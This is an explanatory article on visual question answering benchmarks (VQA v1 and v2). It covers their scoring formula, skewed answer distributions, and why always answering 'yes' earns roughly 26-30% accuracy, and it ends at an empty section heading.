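# Skewed answer distributions in visual question answering, and why always answering "yes" scores well

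## What is closed-ended visual question answering, and how is an answer scored?

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives an image and a written question about it, and has to return a short written answer. Typical questions are "How many slices of pizza are there?", "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" and "What color are her eyes?". Researchers use the task to measure how well a system combines vision with language. In the standard benchmarks, a few short answers, especially "yes", are correct so often that a program that always answers "yes", without reading the question or looking at the image, can earn nearly 30% of the available credit. That score depends on where the questions came from and what counts as a correct answer.

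### The two benchmarks

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the benchmark now called VQA v1. It uses 204,721 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. For each image, three different workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote one question each, for a total of 614,163 questions. The instructions told workers to imagine a smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer from the picture. Workers saw the questions others had already asked about the image and were told to ask only questions that require the image to answer.

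Ten other workers then answered each question while looking at the image. They had to write a brief phrase, not a full sentence or an opinion. The team collected ten answers because people sometimes disagree about the facts and sometimes only about the wording. For example, "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same wall. Each question received 2.70 different answers on average. Almost all answers were very short, and 89.32% were a single word.

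*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the successor, VQA v2. It keeps the COCO photographs, the ten answers per question and the scoring formula, but pairs most questions with a second, similar image that has a different answer. According to the VQA website, the full version was released in April 2017 and has 1,105,904 questions with 11,059,040 human answers. VQA v2 is still in use. For example, EvalScope, a current toolkit for testing AI models, uses the VQA v2 validation questions and scores answers with the same kind of partial credit.

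### From ten human answers to one score

Agrawal and colleagues defined the score of a single answer, its VQA accuracy, as

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer that three or more people gave is fully correct, and an answer that nobody gave scores zero. The benchmark's designers considered softer measures and rejected them. Word2Vec, a method that places words with similar uses close together, tends to put "left" next to "right", but many questions depend on telling such words apart. The usual metrics for machine translation compare runs of several words, and most answers here are a single word.

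"That answer" means the same string of characters, so the scoring program first irons out trivial differences in spelling. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps. The program

- puts everything in lower case
- converts number words to digits
- removes the articles "a", "an" and "the"
- removes full stops, except in decimals
- restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't")
- replaces most other punctuation with a space, while keeping apostrophes (so that "girl's" does not turn into a plural) and colons (for times such as 2:50).

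The human answers go through the same cleaning. According to VQA's *Download* page, the organisers also ran a spelling corrector over them before release.

Agrawal and colleagues add in a footnote that the program applies the formula ten times, leaving out a different one of the ten annotators each time, and averages the results. This makes machine scores comparable with human scores, because a person's answer can only be checked against the answers of the other nine annotators.

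The averaging changes the credit slightly. Suppose m of the ten annotators gave the answer. In m of the ten rounds the program leaves out one of those people, and m − 1 matches remain. In the other 10 − m rounds all m matches remain. So

credit(m) = (m/10) × min((m − 1)/3, 1) + ((10 − m)/10) × min(m/3, 1)

For m = 1 this is 1/10 × 0 + 9/10 × 1/3 = 0.3. For m = 2 it is 2/10 × 1/3 + 8/10 × 2/3 = 0.6. For m = 3 it is 3/10 × 2/3 + 7/10 × 1 = 0.9. When m is 4 or more, at least three matches remain in every round, so the credit is 1.

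| Annotators who gave the answer | Simple formula | Credit after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

Papers differ in which version of the formula they print. *StaR-KVQA* (2025), on questions that need outside knowledge, gives the simple one. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the leave-one-out average, which it uses for TextVQA, a benchmark about text in images. The scoring script also computes this average. Readers can check this in Qwen's *vqa_eval.py*, a copy of the script that accompanies the Qwen-VL model.

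For example, one question in a copy of VQA v2 hosted on Hugging Face is "How many cell phones are on the table?" Five annotators answered 4, two answered 3, and one each answered 1, 2 and 5. A system scores 1 for answering "4", 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "1", "2" or "5", and 0 for any other answer.

On yes/no questions, this lenient scoring can give both answers full or nearly full credit. Seven annotators said "yes" to "Does this look like a healthy meal?" and three said "no", so "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0.9. Asked whether a seagull in a photograph was in danger of getting tangled in some sails, six annotators said "no" and four said "yes". Both answers earn full credit, so a program that always says "yes" loses nothing on this question even though the majority answer is "no". Kafle and Kanan (2016), in their survey *Visual Question Answering*, report that "yes" and "no" both earn full credit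 on more than 13% of yes/no questions.

Longer answers score much lower because the program compares strings rather than meanings. When asked for the two colours on the front of a train, seven annotators wrote "yellow and green" and one wrote "green and yellow", so the first wording earns 1 and the second 0.3. *Tackling VQA with Pretrained Foundation Models without Further Training* (2023) reports that when its system was asked why people were wearing hats, the answers "to keep warm" and "it is cold outside" both scored 0, since no annotator had used those words. Human answers are scored down too. In Agrawal and colleagues' measurements, people who could see the image scored 96.43% on questions that begin "Is there" and 21.50% on questions that begin "Why". I would not take the second figure to mean that people cannot answer "why" questions.

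### Three answer types

Both benchmarks sort their questions into three answer types: yes/no, number and other. The scoring script reports an average for each type as well as the overall average. A separate label, the question type, consists of the first few words of the question, such as "how many" or "is there a".

The two labels often go together, but not always. Another Hugging Face copy of VQA data lists both. "Is there a mirror?" is a yes/no question, while "How many horses are there in this picture?" and "How much do the Granny Smith apples cost?" are number questions. "Is this garden large or small?" starts like a yes/no question, but its type is "other" because people answered "large" or "small". "Other" also covers colours, objects, places, sports and reasons, which makes it the most mixed of the three types. Human agreement varies with the type. In Agrawal and colleagues' study,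 people who could see the image scored 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on number and 72.67% on "other".

### Open-ended in name, closed in practice

Agrawal and colleagues called their task "free-form" and "open-ended", and for the human annotators it was. Nobody gave them a list to choose from, and their one-word answers alone came to 23,234 different words. (There was also a multiple-choice version, with 18 options per question. The options always included the ten most popular answers in the dataset, "yes" among them.)

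Even for the open-ended task, Agrawal and colleagues' best model chose from a fixed list of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training and validation data. It turned the photograph into one list of numbers and the question into another, multiplied the two element by element, and passed the product to a classifier, a network that assigned a probability to each of those 1,000 answers. The model returned the most probable one. More than 22,000 of the one-word answers that people had given were not on the list, so the model could not return them, whatever the image showed.

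The 1,000 answers covered 82.67% of all the answers in those data. The model scored 56.93% overall with a list of 500 answers, 57.75% with 1,000, and 58.15% with 2,000. Doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 added only 0.4 percentage points, so there was little reason to include rarer answers.

Other teams did the same. Of the three models that Goyal and colleagues tested on VQA v2, two chose among 1,000 answers and one among 3,000. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge and calls classification part of the "prevailing approach". The system's list of candidate answers contained all 3,129 correct answers that appeared more than eight times in the training set. About 7% of the training questions had no correct answer on the list. The team kept these questions as examples on which the model should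 give every candidate a low score. For the rest, it trained the model to predict how much credit each candidate would earn, so training used partial credit, as the test did. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) says that the candidates are in principle "the universe of all possible answers", but in practice the most frequent ones.

Newer systems write their answers word by word and have no such list. Hugging Face's *Visual Question Answering* guide shows both kinds of system on one photograph, with the question "Where is he looking?". The answer key gives full credit for "down" and 0.3 each for "at table", "skateboard" and "table". A small classifier, trained on 200 examples that included this one, returned "down". The generative model BLIP-2 returned "He is looking at the crowd", which is a reasonable description of the picture but would score 0. Even a model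 that can write anything must therefore match the answer key to earn credit, so EvalScope specifies a short answer phrase as the output.

In medicine, "closed-ended" has a narrower meaning. It describes a single question that calls for yes or no or names the options itself, as in "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?". Even this definition is applied differently across datasets. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that SLAKE labels such either-or questions as closed, while VQA-Med-2019 contains similar ones without any label. They decided to count only yes/no questions as closed-ended, which gave them 670 out of 2,012. They also write that VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, treats everything except yes/no as open-ended. That conflicts with the original description by Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset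 of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. They counted 878 closed-ended pairs among their free-form questions, and only 811 of these had "yes" or "no" as the answer, so the other 67 must have had different answers.

In both usages, a closed-ended question is one whose answer comes from a small fixed set, most often yes or no. In the medical datasets, the set is clear from the question itself, whereas in VQA v1 and v2, model builders fixed the set by keeping the frequent answers and dropping the others.

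### Grounding, and what a baseline is for

A short list of possible answers makes it easier to be right by luck or habit, and VQA accuracy does not distinguish such answers from ones based on the image. The extent to which an answer depends on what the image shows is usually called its grounding. Agrawal and colleagues described VQA as "naturally grounded in images", meaning that the task requires both the text and the picture. But they also noted that one can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without looking. If the banana in the photograph is yellow, that answer earns full credit, but it is not grounded, because it would have been the same for a green banana.

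Researchers therefore compare a model's score with baselines, which are simple systems that take the same test and are scored with the same formula. A trivial baseline lacks the ability that the test is meant to measure. A model could match its score without that ability, so the baseline's score is the real zero point of the scale. The constant-yes baseline answers "yes" to everything and uses neither the question nor the image. Agrawal and colleagues included it under the name "prior", and Lau and colleagues reported all-"yes" and all-"no" answer sets beside their models' results on closed-ended radiology questions.

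A model can beat a constant answer by reading only the question, so a higher score does not show that it used the image. Checking this requires a blind baseline, a system that receives the question but not the image. Goyal and colleagues built theirs by removing the visual input from an ordinary VQA model. The difference between the two versions' scores measures how much the image contributed.

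## Which answers dominate, and why are they so few?

A system without access to the image can score well only by guessing likely answers. In VQA v1 this is often easy, because "yes" and "no" make up 38% of the annotators' answers.

### The most frequent answers

In an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues list the 250 most frequent answers with their counts. The counts fit the training split, which has 248,349 questions and therefore about 2.48 million answers. These are the top ten:

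| Answer | Count | Share of all answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 566,613 | 22.82% | 22.82% |
| no | 381,307 | 15.35% | 38.17% |
| 2 | 80,031 | 3.22% | 41.39% |
| 1 | 46,537 | 1.87% | 43.26% |
| white | 41,753 | 1.68% | 44.94% |
| 3 | 41,334 | 1.66% | 46.60% |
| red | 33,834 | 1.36% | 47.96% |
| blue | 28,881 | 1.16% | 49.12% |
| 4 | 27,174 | 1.09% | 50.21% |
| green | 22,453 | 0.90% | 51.11% |

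The ten most common answers account for about 51% of the total. The next ten (black, yellow, brown, 5, tennis, baseball, 6, orange, 0 and bathroom) add only 5 percentage points. The 250th most common answer, "50", occurs 716 times, or once for every 791 times "yes" occurs.

The remaining answers form a very long tail. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) count 145,172 different answers in VQA v1. Agrawal and colleagues' list of 1,000 answers contains less than 1% of these but covers 82.67% of all answers given.

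These percentages count individual answers, not questions. If six annotators write "no" and four write "yes", the question adds to both totals. This is one reason the constant-yes baseline scores higher than 22.82%.

"Yes" is the most common answer mainly because so many questions are yes/no questions. Agrawal and colleagues found that 38.37% of questions are of this type, and that 58.83% of the answers to them are "yes". If those answers had split evenly, "yes" would still make up about 19% of all answers, six times the share of "2". The lean towards "yes" adds only three or four percentage points.

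Number questions make up another 12.31%, and "2" is 26.04% of the answers to them. Goyal and colleagues report that "2" is correct for 39% of the questions that begin "How many". The 39% presumably counts questions for which the scoring accepts "2", not individual answers. "How many" questions are 10.28% of the dataset, so even if every "2" answered one of them, "2" would make up only about 31% of their answers.

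Answers about colour are similarly concentrated. Nine words (white, red, blue, green, black, yellow, brown, pink and gray) make up 7.9% of all answers, while 8.98% of questions begin "What color". Some of these words also answer other questions, but the two figures are close, so unusual colours are probably rare.

### The same figures for VQA v2

VQA v2 has almost the same mix of questions as the first version because it mostly repeats those questions with a second image. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the VQA v2 test-dev split, the part of the test set that teams use during development, has 38.36% yes/no questions, 12.31% number questions and 49.33% other. According to *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022), 11% of VQA v2 questions ask "how many" and 9% ask about colour.

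The balance between "yes" and "no" has shifted, and Grand and Belinkov (2019) describe it as near 50/50 in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, while questions such as "What sport is" still have a handful of dominant answers. Goyal and colleagues note that "yes" remains the most common answer overall, but with a nearly even split its share should be closer to 19% than to 23%.

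Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) found in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* that a list of 3,129 answers covers 98.07% of VQA v2 questions. A model that always picked the best answer from that list would score 92.9%. The gap probably comes from partial credit, because the list may contain an answer that one annotator gave but not the one that most of them gave.

### How long are the answers?

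In VQA v1, 89.32% of answers have one word, 6.91% have two and 2.74% have three, which leaves about 1% for anything longer. In VQA v2, 89% of answers also have one word. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues compare VQA v2 with three other datasets. A program generated GQA's questions from templates, blind people asked VizWiz's questions about their own photographs, and Visual Genome's questions are about whole images or marked regions of them.

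| Dataset | One-word answers | Answers on the list | Validation questions the list can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 89% | 3,129 | 98.07% |
| GQA | 81% | 1,533 | 99.79% |
| VizWiz | 67% | 3,112 | 97.01% |
| Visual Genome | 57% | 3,449 | 76.55% |

Visual Genome has no yes/no questions and the fewest one-word answers, and even the longest list covers only about three quarters of it. Comparing it with VQA v2 and VizWiz is a little unfair, because they have ten human answers per question instead of one, which gives a list more chances to match. But GQA also has one answer per question, and a list half as long covers nearly all of it.

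Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Yes" is usually a single token, while "skateboarding" may take several, depending on the tokenizer (the program that splits the text). A generative model may therefore need more than one step to produce some of the one-word answers that make up the 89%. For a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers, length makes no difference. "Black and white", the most frequent answer with more than one word, is a single item on the list, just like "white".

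### The instruction to be brief

The answers are short largely because Agrawal and colleagues told workers to use as few words as possible and warned that they would reject work that broke the rules. For example, workers had to write "kitchen" instead of "It is a kitchen", "yes" instead of "You bet it is!", and "10" instead of "Ten".

Other rules also pushed workers towards common answers. Workers had to answer as most other people would, and to give their best guess if they did not know something, such as the breed of a dog. "Maybe", "unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together make up only 0.2% of the answers.

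Shin, Ushiku and Harada (2016), in *The Color of the Cat is Gray*, turned the short answers of VQA v1 into full sentences. They used the most frequent answer to each of the 369,861 training and validation questions. Their software puts the answer in place of the question phrase, reorders the words and adjusts the verb. For example, "Does the man have a mustache?" with the answer "no" becomes "No, the man does not have a mustache." They called the resulting dataset FSVQA, for full-sentence VQA, and also made a larger version with extra questions and answers from COCO's image captions.

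| | VQA v1 | FSVQA | FSVQA with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | 369,861 | 369,861 | 986,628 |
| Average words per answer | 1.11 | 6.05 | 10.33 |
| Different answers | 22,497 | 248,223 | 853,001 |
| Share covered by the top 1,000 answers | 86.56% | 12.66% | 4.83% |

(The VQA v1 figure is higher than the 82.67% above because Shin and colleagues kept only one answer per question, which removes many rare ones.)

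The yes/no questions changed the most, going from two different answers before the rewriting to 98,700 after it. No small list of complete answers can cover a dataset like that, so a classifier with 1,000 options would fail on most of it.

However, the answers did not become harder to guess. Nearly all the variety comes from repeating the content of the question in each sentence. In the mustache example, the image determines only whether the sentence is positive or negative. A program that applied the same rules and always began with "Yes" would get exactly as many yes/no questions right as the constant-yes baseline does on the short versions. The small number of different answers is thus an artefact of the instruction to be brief, which was sensible because short answers made automatic scoring possible. That instruction does not explain why "yes" is more common than "no".

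### Normalisation

The clean-up before scoring also concentrates the distribution, because it merges different spellings of the same answer. The effect is probably small, since workers already had instructions to write plain "yes" or "no" and to use digits, which left little to merge among the most frequent answers.

The official scoring program also counts many equivalent answers as different. The top 250 include both "plane" (1,439) and "airplane" (1,247), "bike" (1,267) and "bicycle" (973), and "kite" (3,852) and "kites" (1,979). A program that matched synonyms and plurals would count fewer different answers. The benchmark's designers chose how finely to divide answers, so this cause is also an artefact.

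### The questions people choose to ask

About a third of VQA v1 questions begin with "is the", "is this", "is there", "are", "do" or "does". Most of these allow only two answers, whatever the image shows. By contrast, 2.90% begin with "where" and 1.20% with "why".

Besides the smart-robot prompt, the workers who wrote the questions had instructions to ask something specific to the scene and to avoid repeating questions across images. These instructions should have produced more variety, yet *C-VQA* (2017) reports that 46.06% of validation questions also occur word for word in the training split. For 32.49%, both the question and the answer occur there.

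The questions were mostly simple, too. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) looked at 10,000 VQA questions for which other workers had estimated the age needed to answer. By those estimates, a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. I suspect simple questions were just the quickest to write, though none of these figures shows why people chose them.

Agrawal and colleagues used the same question-writing interface for 50,000 clip-art scenes of cartoon people, animals and objects, and the mix of questions and answers was nearly the same as for COCO's photographs. Yes/no questions made up 40.66% of the total and number questions 14.48%. "Yes" made up 55.86% of the answers to the yes/no questions, and 90.51% of all answers were one word long. The photographs are therefore not the main reason for the mix, and its general shape must come from the instructions and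 from people's habits when they write questions about pictures.

OK-VQA tests this by changing the questions and keeping the answers short, whereas FSVQA kept the questions and lengthened the answers. Marino and colleagues showed workers COCO images and again asked them to fool a smart robot, but this time with questions that required outside knowledge. Workers were told not to ask what was in the image or how many of something there were. Many still asked for counts or wrote questions that didn't need the image, so the researchers filtered the 86,700 questions by hand and kept 34,921.

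They then removed questions so that no answer was the annotators' most common response to more than five questions. They also dropped questions on which the annotators did not agree at all, which left 14,055 questions.

Short answers can be varied. The average answer in OK-VQA has 1.3 words, against 1.2 for VQA v2 in the same comparison, but its most frequent answers are "ski", "bake", "surf", "skateboard" and "cook" rather than "yes" or "2". The 2,000 most frequent answers cover 88.5% of the test set, a share similar to that in VQA v1, but the test set has only 5,046 questions. With a limit of five questions per leading answer, these need at least 1,010 different leading answers. It is unclear from OK-VQA how much of the variety comes from the new instructions and how much from the filter, though the filter alone rules out a dominant answer.

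Sheng and colleagues replaced the imaginary robot with a real model, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge. Workers saw an image and tried to find a question the model would get wrong, which took about five attempts on average. Other workers then checked that the model had failed and that the question needed the image. In the resulting dataset, AdVQA, yes/no questions make up only 17.89% of the test set, while number questions make up 41.91%. "No" is the most common answer.

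Part of this change comes from the filter, which keeps only questions a model got wrong. A model that guesses gets about half of all yes/no questions right, so fewer of them pass. Even so, the share of yes/no questions fell by more than half with nearly the same kind of image and a similar instruction. That share clearly depends on how a benchmark collects its questions, and I would count it as an artefact.

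### People ask about what they can see

The question writers could see the image, and people seldom ask about things that are not there. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias, following earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. In their example, people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when they can see one.

As a result, 79% of the VQA v1 questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", according to Kafle and Kanan. For "Is there a clock", Goyal and colleagues report 98%.

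"Yes" is a more common answer than "no" because of what people choose to ask. Any photograph lacks far more kinds of object than it contains, so questions about randomly chosen objects would nearly always have the answer "no".

Kafle and Kanan avoided this in their own dataset, TDIUC (Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge). They used COCO's object labels to generate questions about both present and absent objects. To keep the questions from being too easy, they preferred absent objects that would fit the scene, such as a truck rather than a couch in a street scene. This allowed them to balance "yes" and "no", so the imbalance is not inherent in the photographs.

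The same bias may affect counting, since few people ask how many dogs are in a picture without dogs. In the VQA v1 list, "0" occurs 8,812 times, less often than "6".

Priming does not explain all of the lean towards "yes". Questions that begin "Is there" make up only 3.60% of the dataset, and 79% of them have the answer "yes". They therefore contribute roughly one of the three or four percentage points that "yes" gains over an even split. The rest must come from other yes/no questions, though some of those lean towards "no". Goyal and colleagues found, for example, that the answer to "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time.

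Blind people who photograph something and ask about it cannot choose their questions by looking at the image. Their questions in VizWiz are also less uniform than those in VQA v2. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) reports that 27.88% begin with a word that starts fewer than 5% of questions, against 13.4% in VQA v2. Most VizWiz questions still begin with "What", which does little to narrow down the possible answers.

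### Yellow bananas and too much tennis

Some answers are frequent because they reflect regularities in the world. Most bananas are yellow, and people do not fly. When Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar photograph in which the banana was not yellow, the task was often impossible. They doubt that COCO contains any photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is something other than "no". Any dataset of ordinary photographs will contain such regularities, and a system that learns them has learned facts about the world.

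Other regularities are true only of COCO, not of the world in general. "Tennis" answers 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". In the list of frequent answers, "tennis" occurs 10,941 times and "soccer" 2,504 times, while "basketball" is not in the top 250. "Giraffe" and "giraffes" together occur 4,799 times, compared with 3,355 for "cow" and "cows". "Winter" is more than four times as frequent as "summer". Marino and colleagues had the same problem before they filtered OK-VQA, because many workers who saw snow asked which season it was.

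These answers are correct for their photographs. The skew comes from which photographs COCO contains and which of them prompt questions about sport, animals or the season. Because the training and test images come from the same collection, a model can learn that "tennis" is a good guess and score better on the test by using it.

People's guesses offer another way to separate general knowledge from the peculiarities of the dataset. When Agrawal and colleagues had workers answer questions without the images, the distributions of colours, numbers and even "yes" and "no" were "surprisingly different" from those of people who saw the images. This is only limited evidence that common sense does not reproduce the dataset's frequencies, because the instructions asked for a plausible answer. If everyone gives the most typical colour for each object, the guesses will vary less than the real colours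 do.

The frequent answers in VQA v2 also cover some datasets much better than others. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues calculated the highest score a perfect model could get on other datasets if it had to choose from the 3,129 VQA v2 answers. The limit was 96.7% on GQA, 65.1% on Visual Genome and only 43.6% on VizWiz. With a list made from VizWiz's own answers, the limit on VizWiz rises to 86.2%.

Much of that last gap probably comes from the single answer "unanswerable." It applies to about 28% of VizWiz questions, often because the photograph is blurred or misses the object, and VQA v2 annotators did not have that option. That would still leave about 15 percentage points of the gap unexplained. Another 21% of VizWiz questions require reading text in the image, and the words on a package or a screen are unlikely to be among the most frequent answers about COCO photographs.

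## Why does always answering "yes" score so well?

Always answering "yes" scores 29.66% on VQA v1 and 25.98% on VQA v2. Nearly all of that comes from yes/no questions, which make up about two fifths of the test questions. On these, "yes" scores well over 50%, even in VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common.

### The score by answer type

Agrawal and colleagues tested the baseline that always answers "yes" on the test-dev split of VQA v1. Goyal and colleagues tested it on the test-standard split of VQA v2, the part of the test set meant for published results.

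| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1, test-dev | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| VQA v2, test-standard | 25.98 | 61.20 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

The overall score is an average over all questions, so each answer type counts in proportion to its share w of the questions. For VQA v1,

29.66 = w(yes/no) × 70.81 + w(number) × 0.39 + w(other) × 1.15

The three shares add up to 1. The scores on number and "other" questions are so close to zero that the split between these two types barely affects the calculated yes/no share. If all the remaining questions were number questions, the yes/no share would be (29.66 − 0.39) / (70.81 − 0.39) = 41.6%. If they were all "other", it would be (29.66 − 1.15) / (70.81 − 1.15) = 40.9%. The same calculation for VQA v2 gives 42.1% and 41.3%.

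Agrawal and colleagues' best model, tested on the same questions, provides a second equation. It scored 80.50 on yes/no, 36.77 on number, 43.08 on other and 57.75 overall. Solving the two equations together gives 41.0% yes/no questions, 10.9% number and 48.0% other. With these shares, the formula reproduces the overall scores of the other eight systems on that split to within 0.03 points, so the shares are probably right.

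They differ from the published shares, though. Agrawal and colleagues' figure of 38.37% for yes/no questions comes from the training data, and the test set apparently has more of them, though it is unclear why. Sheng and colleagues' figure of 38.36% for the VQA v2 test-dev split is hard to reconcile with these scores.

Always answering "yes" scores differently on different splits, which matters when comparing baselines. On the validation split, Goyal and colleagues report 27.38 for constant "yes" on VQA v1 and 24.04 on VQA v2, about two points lower than on the test splits. If "yes" scores the same on each answer type in validation as in test, both figures imply that about 38% of validation questions are yes/no questions, and the scores differ only because the mix of questions does.

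"Yes" even scores a little on questions that are not yes/no questions. The VQA annotation files give each question one answer type and one most frequent answer, but some annotators may have answered differently. If most people answer "large" to an either-or question and one writes "yes", then "yes" scores 0.3. One such annotator on every 26th "other" question would be enough to produce the 1.15%. In a more extreme case from Kafle and Kanan, five of the ten annotators answered "yes" to "Why would you say this woman is strong?", which makes "yes" a fully correct answer. The other five described her headstand in five different ways.

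### Why "yes" earns more than its share

In VQA v1, "yes" makes up 58.83% of the annotators' answers to yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scores 70.81% on the test-dev split. Shin and colleagues got almost the same score, 70.97%, so the gap is not specific to that split. It also appears in the clip-art scenes, where "yes" makes up 55.86% of the answers to yes/no questions. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) found in *Yin and Yang* that always answering "yes" scores 68.67% on those questions.

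The gap comes from the scoring formula. For example, "yes" earns full credit when only four of ten annotators gave that answer. The credit for "yes" is never lower than its share of the answers, and it is higher whenever the annotators disagree. The same is true of "no", so both answers earn more than their share on a disputed question.

The following made-up set of ten yes/no questions has roughly the same proportions as VQA v1:

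| Question | Annotators saying "yes" | Annotators saying "no" | Credit for "yes" | Credit for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

"Yes" makes up 59% of the answers here and is the majority answer to six of the ten questions. Always answering "yes" scores 72%, while always answering "no" scores 53%. The two scores add up to 125% rather than 100% because some questions give credit for both answers.

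Kafle and Kanan found that "yes" is the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions in the training and validation data of VQA v1. If only the majority answer counted, always answering "yes" would score 58%. It already earns full credit on those questions, so the other 13 points or so of its score must come from the 42% on which most annotators did not say "yes". It earns about 0.3 on average on each of these (12.8 / 42), as much as if exactly one annotator had said "yes".

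In reality the disagreement is less even. If "no" is the majority answer on about half of the 13% of questions where both answers earn full credit, that half accounts for 6 or 7 of the 13 points. The rest would come from questions where one to three people said "yes".

Kafle and Kanan argue that always giving the same answer to yes/no questions should ideally score around 50%, and they call 71% "excessively inflated". Eight years later, the survey *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024) still lists the high scores for both "yes" and "no" as a weakness of the metric.

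Zhang and colleagues' clip-art experiment comes closer to separating the effect of partial credit from the effect of skewed answers. They asked workers to change a scene as little as possible to flip the answer to a yes/no question, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud, and put both scenes in the test set. Their baseline always answered "no", the more common answer in the resulting training set, and scored 63.85% on the nearly balanced test set. They attribute the excess over 50% to the partial credit for answers on which annotators disagree.

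The balance was not perfect, because 20.48% of the test set had no counterpart with the opposite answer. In some cases the clip-art library lacked the necessary pieces, such as rain, and in others the ten annotators did not give the answer the worker had intended. If "no" were the majority answer to all of these unpaired questions, it would be correct for them and for half of the remaining 79.52%, or 60.2% of the test set. Even in this extreme case, the baseline scored 3.6 points more than a strict majority rule would give it. If the unpaired questions were evenly divided between "yes" and "no", the difference would be almost 14 points.

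*BinaryVQA* (2023), a set of yes/no questions, doesn't have this leniency. One of its scores is averaged over random subsets with 2,000 "yes" and 2,000 "no" questions each. Always giving the same answer scores exactly 50% on these subsets, because it is right on only half the questions and earns nothing for the rest.

### How much is skew, and how much is lenient scoring?

Goyal and colleagues give no exact share of "yes" answers for VQA v2, so an estimate has to start from the near-even split that Grand and Belinkov describe.

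Assuming that exactly half of the yes/no questions have "yes" as the majority answer, any constant answer would earn 50 of the 61.20 points under a strict majority rule. The skew adds nothing, and the remaining 11.2 points come from lenient scoring. For VQA v1, the same calculation gives 50 points, plus 8 from the skew and 12.8 from lenient scoring.

Multiplying these figures by the yes/no share of each test set gives each part's contribution to the overall score. All entries are calculated from the published scores, and the VQA v2 column also depends on the assumed even split. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

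| Source of credit for constant "yes" | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance on yes/no questions | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Skew towards "yes" | 3.3 | about 0 |
| Credit for "yes" when most annotators disagree | 5.3 | about 4.6 |
| Number and other questions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overall score | 29.7 | 26.0 |

By far the largest part of the score comes from the many questions that have only two likely answers. Even with strict majority scoring, always answering "yes" would earn about 24% on VQA v1 and 21% on VQA v2. The lean towards "yes" over "no" adds less than lenient scoring does on VQA v1, and probably adds almost nothing on VQA v2.

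The VQA v2 estimate is rough. If "yes" were the majority answer to 52% of the yes/no questions, the skew would account for 2 of the 61.20 points and lenient scoring for 9.2. If "yes" still earned 0.3 on average when most annotators disagree, as it does in VQA v1, it could be the majority answer to only 44% of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with "yes" being the most common answer overall. More likely, minority "yes" answers are somewhat rarer in VQA v2 and earn about 0.22 on average.

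### An image-only model scores lower

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a model that received the image but not the question. It converted the image into 4,096 numbers using VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects, and then chose from the usual list of 1,000 answers. It scored 28.13% overall, 1.5 percentage points below always answering "yes".

| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
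| Constant "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Image-only model | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |

The image helped a little with the "other" questions, adding about 1.3 points to the overall score, but the model lost about 2.8 points on yes/no questions. Three people each wrote a different question about every photograph, and the model was not shown which one it was answering. For a photograph of a tennis match, "tennis" may be a good guess if the question is about the sport, but on a yes/no question it loses the credit that "yes" would probably have earned.

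Results on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark support this explanation. The same model could only choose from the 18 options listed for each question, and its yes/no score rose to 69.87%. Most of its losses on these questions must therefore have come from answers that were not among the options. Its overall score rose to 30.53%, just above the score for always answering "yes", which stayed at 29.66% because "yes" is always an option. *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017), a paper on writing better wrong options, points out that a machine that is not given the question cannot tell directly whether the answer should be "yes", "no" or something else.

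Other systems that were not given the question did no better. Kafle and Kanan's survey lists an image-only model with 29.59% on VQA v1, almost the same as constant "yes". Agrawal and colleagues gave a model only a written caption of the image, and it scored 26.70% on the validation split, where constant "yes" gets 27.38%. The images contain useful information, but without the question a system cannot tell which part of it to use.

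### So do people who cannot see the image

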